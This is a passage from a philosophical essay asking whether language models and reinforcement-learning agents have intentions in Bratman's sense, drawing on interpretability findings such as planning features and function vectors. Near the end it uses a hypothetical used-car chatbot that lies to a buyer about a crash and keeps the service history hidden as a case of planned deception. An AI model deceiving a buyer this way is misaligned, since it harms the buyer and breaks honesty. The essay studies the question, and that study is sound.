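They then gave the model the single word "common" with no examples. When they added the vector for opposites, the model answered "rare". Other vectors made models translate from English to Spanish or name a country's capital.

A function vector is more abstract than the "rabbit" feature because the same vector leads to "down" in one context and "rare" in another. In this respect it is like the intention to find a well-paid job, which many jobs would satisfy.

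Williams finds that both output features and function vectors do fairly well on abstraction and distance in time, though the distances are short by human standards. Friedman and Duede put these distances at ten tokens or more. The evidence for planning is stronger for output features, because the research on function vectors didn't examine how such states affect one another. Both do worst on commitment. Williams's main concern there is that rival candidates stay active at the same time.

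In the interview, Williams calls the case for planning fairly strong. Friedman and Duede's account of the preprint is more guarded, because the states constrain one another without fully excluding alternatives. The two descriptions are compatible if the evidence for means-end reasoning is stronger than the evidence for filtering, as it is in the table.

Williams doubts that there must be a clean answer to whether models have intentions. Intentions may have a cluster of typical features, and a state with only some of them could remain an edge case. According to the preprint's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. Williams also wrote a more optimistic paper on AI artists with Nina Rajcic and others, listed on the same page. They distinguish three kinds of intention that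 philosophers have thought necessary for making art, and argue that some generative models may have all three.

### A cause or a function

Whether the "rabbit" feature has a directive function depends on what we mean by a function. On a minimal view, a state has the function of producing a word if that is its causal role in the system. Some philosophers also require a history of selection. They say the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. By this standard, the feature has a directive function only if training preserved it because of what it made the model write.

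In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text without generating any of its own. A state for "rabbit" at the end of one line could help it predict how a poet's next line will end, and training could preserve the state as a forecast. When the model later writes verse, the state helps produce the ending it forecasts, but that may be a side effect. Williams suggests that whether it is a side effect could differ between models, because some also generate text during later training.

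The same state might also have different functions at different times. While a model processes a long prompt, it produces no words, so its states may only describe the text. They could become directive once the model starts to write.

Bratman's theory doesn't require an intention to have a particular history, so a state with the right causal role would satisfy it. History matters more to philosophers who think it determines what a state represents. For them, the Sokoban agent is an easier case than a language model that has completed only its first stage of training. The agent acted throughout its training, so training could have preserved states because of the actions they caused.

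### Triggers and representations

A state can cause a behavior without representing it. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing doesn't represent an order to contract. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers and asks what else a state needs to represent an outcome.

Ward argues that a state represents an outcome only if it can lead to that outcome through different behaviours. One state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the monkey to grasp a slippery object or an awkwardly shaped one, using different fingers each time. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that the state represents the outcome explains how the outcome stays the same in these cases while the behaviour varies, whereas a simple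 causal explanation is enough for the nerve cell.

The state must also make a specific contribution, so that fine-grained changes in the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. The parts of the brain that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they help with nearly everything else too, so they don't represent throwing. For Ward, a state can meet the standard even if it has led to only one behaviour, as long as it would have led to another if, say, something had blocked the arm's usual path.

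The Sokoban agent's planned push meets this standard fairly well. Wherever the agent is standing, it works out how to walk to the correct side of the box, so different movements lead to the same push. The vector that makes Qwen3-8B call a tool might be only a trigger, because it acted on the next token, before the model could reach the call in different ways.

For "rabbit", the answer depends on how we count behaviours. Claude reached the word through different lines in different poems, but different poems would have had different lines anyway. Ward recognises the general problem. If we divide behaviours finely enough, a heart that can beat 80 or 90 times a minute has two ways of circulating blood, and so would count as representing that result. Ward suggests either letting the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, or counting only those that matter to the part of the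 system that uses the state.

When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced a comparison with another phrase. This is better evidence, because the poem up to that point stayed the same and the state affected the words leading to the rhyme. The missing test of tracking, forcing an awkward word into the line, would be more convincing still, and would be relevant to both Ward's condition and Bratman's.

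Clearly meeting Ward's condition wouldn't make a state an intention, because the condition concerns whether the state represents an outcome, while Bratman's roles concern what else the state does in the system's reasoning. The premotor state meets the condition, for example, but Bratman would presumably call it an executive representation rather than an intention.

### Looking at behaviour instead

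Friedman and Duede object to checking an internal state against a list of criteria. They argue that two different mental states can meet the same criteria, and that often only behaviour in varied settings will distinguish them. One of their examples is Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A builder may believe that a beam can carry two tonnes but accept, for safety's sake, that it can carry only one. What she accepts depends on the stakes, while what she believes should depend on the evidence. Probes trained on true and false sentences are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, so we would have to change the stakes and watch what the system does.

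They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects by detecting distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They tried narrow signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

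Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying how a model's behaviour changes as they vary its training, standing instructions, kinds of prompt and tools, and how much of a conversation it is given. They also recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. The steering experiments severely test whether a state affects a word, but they are a poor test of whether that state is an intention, because an executive representation would pass just as easily.

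Some researchers already infer intentions from behaviour. Francis Rhys Ward (not Zina Ward) defines the intention behind an action in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing it. The definition uses a formal model of cause and effect, and researchers can apply it to language models without looking inside them.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. They worry most that a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting goal.

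They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so that an agent playing chess has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or the varied behaviour might come from one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. Both answers would need evidence, and the second could easily be made to fit any behaviour, because almost any reply might please someone.

Coding agents show richer behaviour, in that they break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the goal, that an agent may remember nothing from earlier sessions, and that its behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences. The first two points are weak objections on Bratman's theory, because an employee can intend to finish a job her manager gave her, and an intention to fix a program need last only until it is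 fixed. The third is more serious, because the influences might favour different actions without the agent ever settling on one.

The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that Bratman's roles already concern behaviour, so applying them takes more than finding a suspicious pattern in the activations. For example, we can see filtering in the options an agent drops and tracking in how it responds to failure. But behaviour alone can also mislead. A simulated host can play a consistent game of Bulls-and-Cows without ever picking a number, and Leela can seem to be following a plan when it is actually rebuilding it at every move. To separate these cases from real planning, we need to know whether an earlier state affects what the system does later.

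In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for studying behaviour and internal representations together, and apply it to an agent navigating a grid towards a goal. Friedman and Duede also accept a role for interpretability, provided that behaviour guides it. Their criticism applies most strongly to the narrow range of settings in which researchers have tested each plan-like state.

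### Planning as simulation

The anonymous conference paper *Plans, Planning, and Intention* objects to Bratman's theory itself. Its argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its choices. Some of these agents also learn a model of their environment, which gives the probability that each action will lead to each new situation. They plan by simulating sequences of actions with this model and comparing the expected results.

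Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70 per cent of the time and a blue room 30 per cent of the time, and the right door reverses these figures. Each room offers further choices, and the best one pays 0.8 on average in the red room and 0.2 in the blue. The agent can value each door by looking ahead:

value of a door = sum, over the rooms, of (chance of reaching the room × value of the best choice there)

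The left door is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the right door 0.38. If the value of the best choice in the blue room later rises to 0.9, the doors are worth 0.83 and 0.87. An agent that simulates the results will then choose the right door, although the doors haven't changed. Experiments on complex choices often find this kind of sensitivity, and the paper treats it as evidence of planning by simulation.

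If planning is simulation, it is part of making the decision. Bratman then appears to have the order wrong, because in his theory an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. Agents that plan by simulation also evaluate means and ends together, so the value of getting a drink depends on what the agent would have to do to get it, including how it would move its arm.

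Part of this dispute is about the word "planning". Bratman can agree that people imagine the consequences before they decide, and that a difficult journey is a reason not to choose a destination, but he would call this deliberation. He claims that something changes once they have decided, even though many details remain open. A task with two quick choices leaves little time for that change to matter.

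The door example also shows what a settled plan would add. After the blue room improves, the right door is better by only 0.04. An agent that simulates everything afresh will switch to the right door, but one that has settled on the left door and arranged other things around that choice might reasonably keep to it, as Bratman's theatregoer does.

Bratman and colleagues had already considered an agent that could work out, at every instant, which available action had the highest expected value. Real agents lack the time for this, so they have a reason to stop simulating and keep the result, even if they reached it by simulation.

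The Sokoban agent suggests that reinforcement learning needn't produce the kind of planning the paper describes, since the agent seems to rely on a stored route instead of comparing the outcomes of complete plans. But the paper is partly right about the order of events. The agent's choice between two routes emerges while it is still extending them, so it doesn't settle on an end before looking for means. Bratman's sequence may be simpler than what happens in this network, and perhaps in people too.

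### Whether a network can break a norm

Someone who intends to be at lunch in town and on a plane at the same time has made a mistake. When researchers cut the connections between two of the Sokoban agent's channels, two incompatible routes stayed active. Something had gone wrong in the network, but it sounds odd to call the agent irrational. Intentions are subject to norms, which a description of causes and effects seems to leave out.

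The norms on intention can be strict. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something generally think they will do it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is why a man seems to be joking when he says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. The joke depends on our knowing that he isn't entitled to plan this.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the intentions behind human communication as fairly stable and coherent with a speaker's other intentions and beliefs. They think the rational requirements on these intentions don't straightforwardly apply to language models. They also wrote that models lack a human capacity for long-term planning. That claim is harder to maintain now that coding agents work through long tasks. But even if an agent completes a very long task, it may still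 be unclear whether any norm applied to it.

A partial reply is that the norms have effects. In the podcast interview, Williams describes a rational pressure that is also causal, since people tend to avoid inconsistent intentions because such intentions are irrational. If a network contained nothing like this pressure, we would have good reason not to credit it with intentions. But if two states inhibit each other, that is only weak evidence of such pressure. The Sokoban agent's channels for "down" and "right" compete at a square on every board, whatever else the agent has learned.

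A more demanding experiment would use plans that come into conflict only when the agent learns something new. For example, a scheduling agent might book two meetings half an hour apart on opposite sides of a river, then read during another task that the bridge is closed. If it moved one meeting without anyone mentioning the clash, it would be adjusting its plans to fit its new beliefs about the world. Bratman's norm of strong consistency requires this of people, and a fixed inhibition between two states couldn't explain it.

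Even so, a critic can say that the agent only behaves as if a norm applied to it. One could respond by appealing again to functions: a heart that doesn't pump is defective, and if training preserved a state because it got boxes to targets, a planned route through a wall is similarly a failure by the network's own standard. But a defective heart isn't irrational, so this standard is weaker than Bratman's.

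Another response comes from mindshaping, a view of the mind that Friedman and Duede discuss. On this view, we attribute intentions to each other both to predict behaviour and to hold people to those intentions, and people become more predictable by learning to meet others' expectations. If developers and users required a model to keep its stated plan or openly withdraw it, and the model learned to comply, a norm would apply to it in practice.

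None of these replies shows that an artificial planner has the reason to be consistent that Bratman finds in people, which depends partly on the value of governing one's own life. Anyone who wants to blame a model for having conflicting plans would need to show more than that its states play the six roles. The objection matters much less for predicting whether a model will drop a revealing option or repair a failed lie, because the causal side of the roles is enough for that.

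### What a single pass can hold

An intention normally influences later reasoning. A forward pass ends with one set of probabilities for the next token, so it may seem too short to contain an intention.

The layers within a pass still run in order, so a middle layer can represent something that higher layers then use, as when Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A state in a middle layer could in principle settle a question, exclude some options from the remaining computation, and help the higher layers find a means. But no new outside information arrives during the pass, so the state can't persist despite a late reason to change or adjust after a failed attempt. Stability and tracking therefore don't meaningfully apply within a pass.

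Philosophers who start from action might not object that a state lasts for only one pass. John McDowell (2011) distinguishes a prior intention, which comes before the action, from an intention in action, and points out that people can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, without a prior intention. A state that lasts for one pass would be more like an intention in action. Brozzo (2021) rejects the division into two kinds in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. If Brozzo is right, we can't dismiss a state merely because it concerns what the system is doing now.

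Bratman starts from plans made in advance, so by his standard a state that lasts only until the next token is a poor candidate for a plan. Neither of his reasons for having plans applies to it, because it saves no later deliberation and gives others nothing to rely on.

The relevant duration is how long a state could go on having effects, which the length of the forward pass doesn't determine. Bratman's traveller to Boston has an intention even if she dies before she can act on it. Similarly, a pass might leave a state in the cache that would have guided the next fifty words if the software hadn't stopped after one. If the state would also have filled the other roles of an intention over those fifty words, it could be an intention from the pass in which it formed.

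The used-car chatbot could answer "no" in a single pass when the buyer asks about a crash. That answer would be the first step of a plan if the state that produced it later led the chatbot to choose the careful owner as a reassuring detail and keep the service history out of the conversation. If the state had no later effect, the lie would be like the one the third technician blurted out on the phone.
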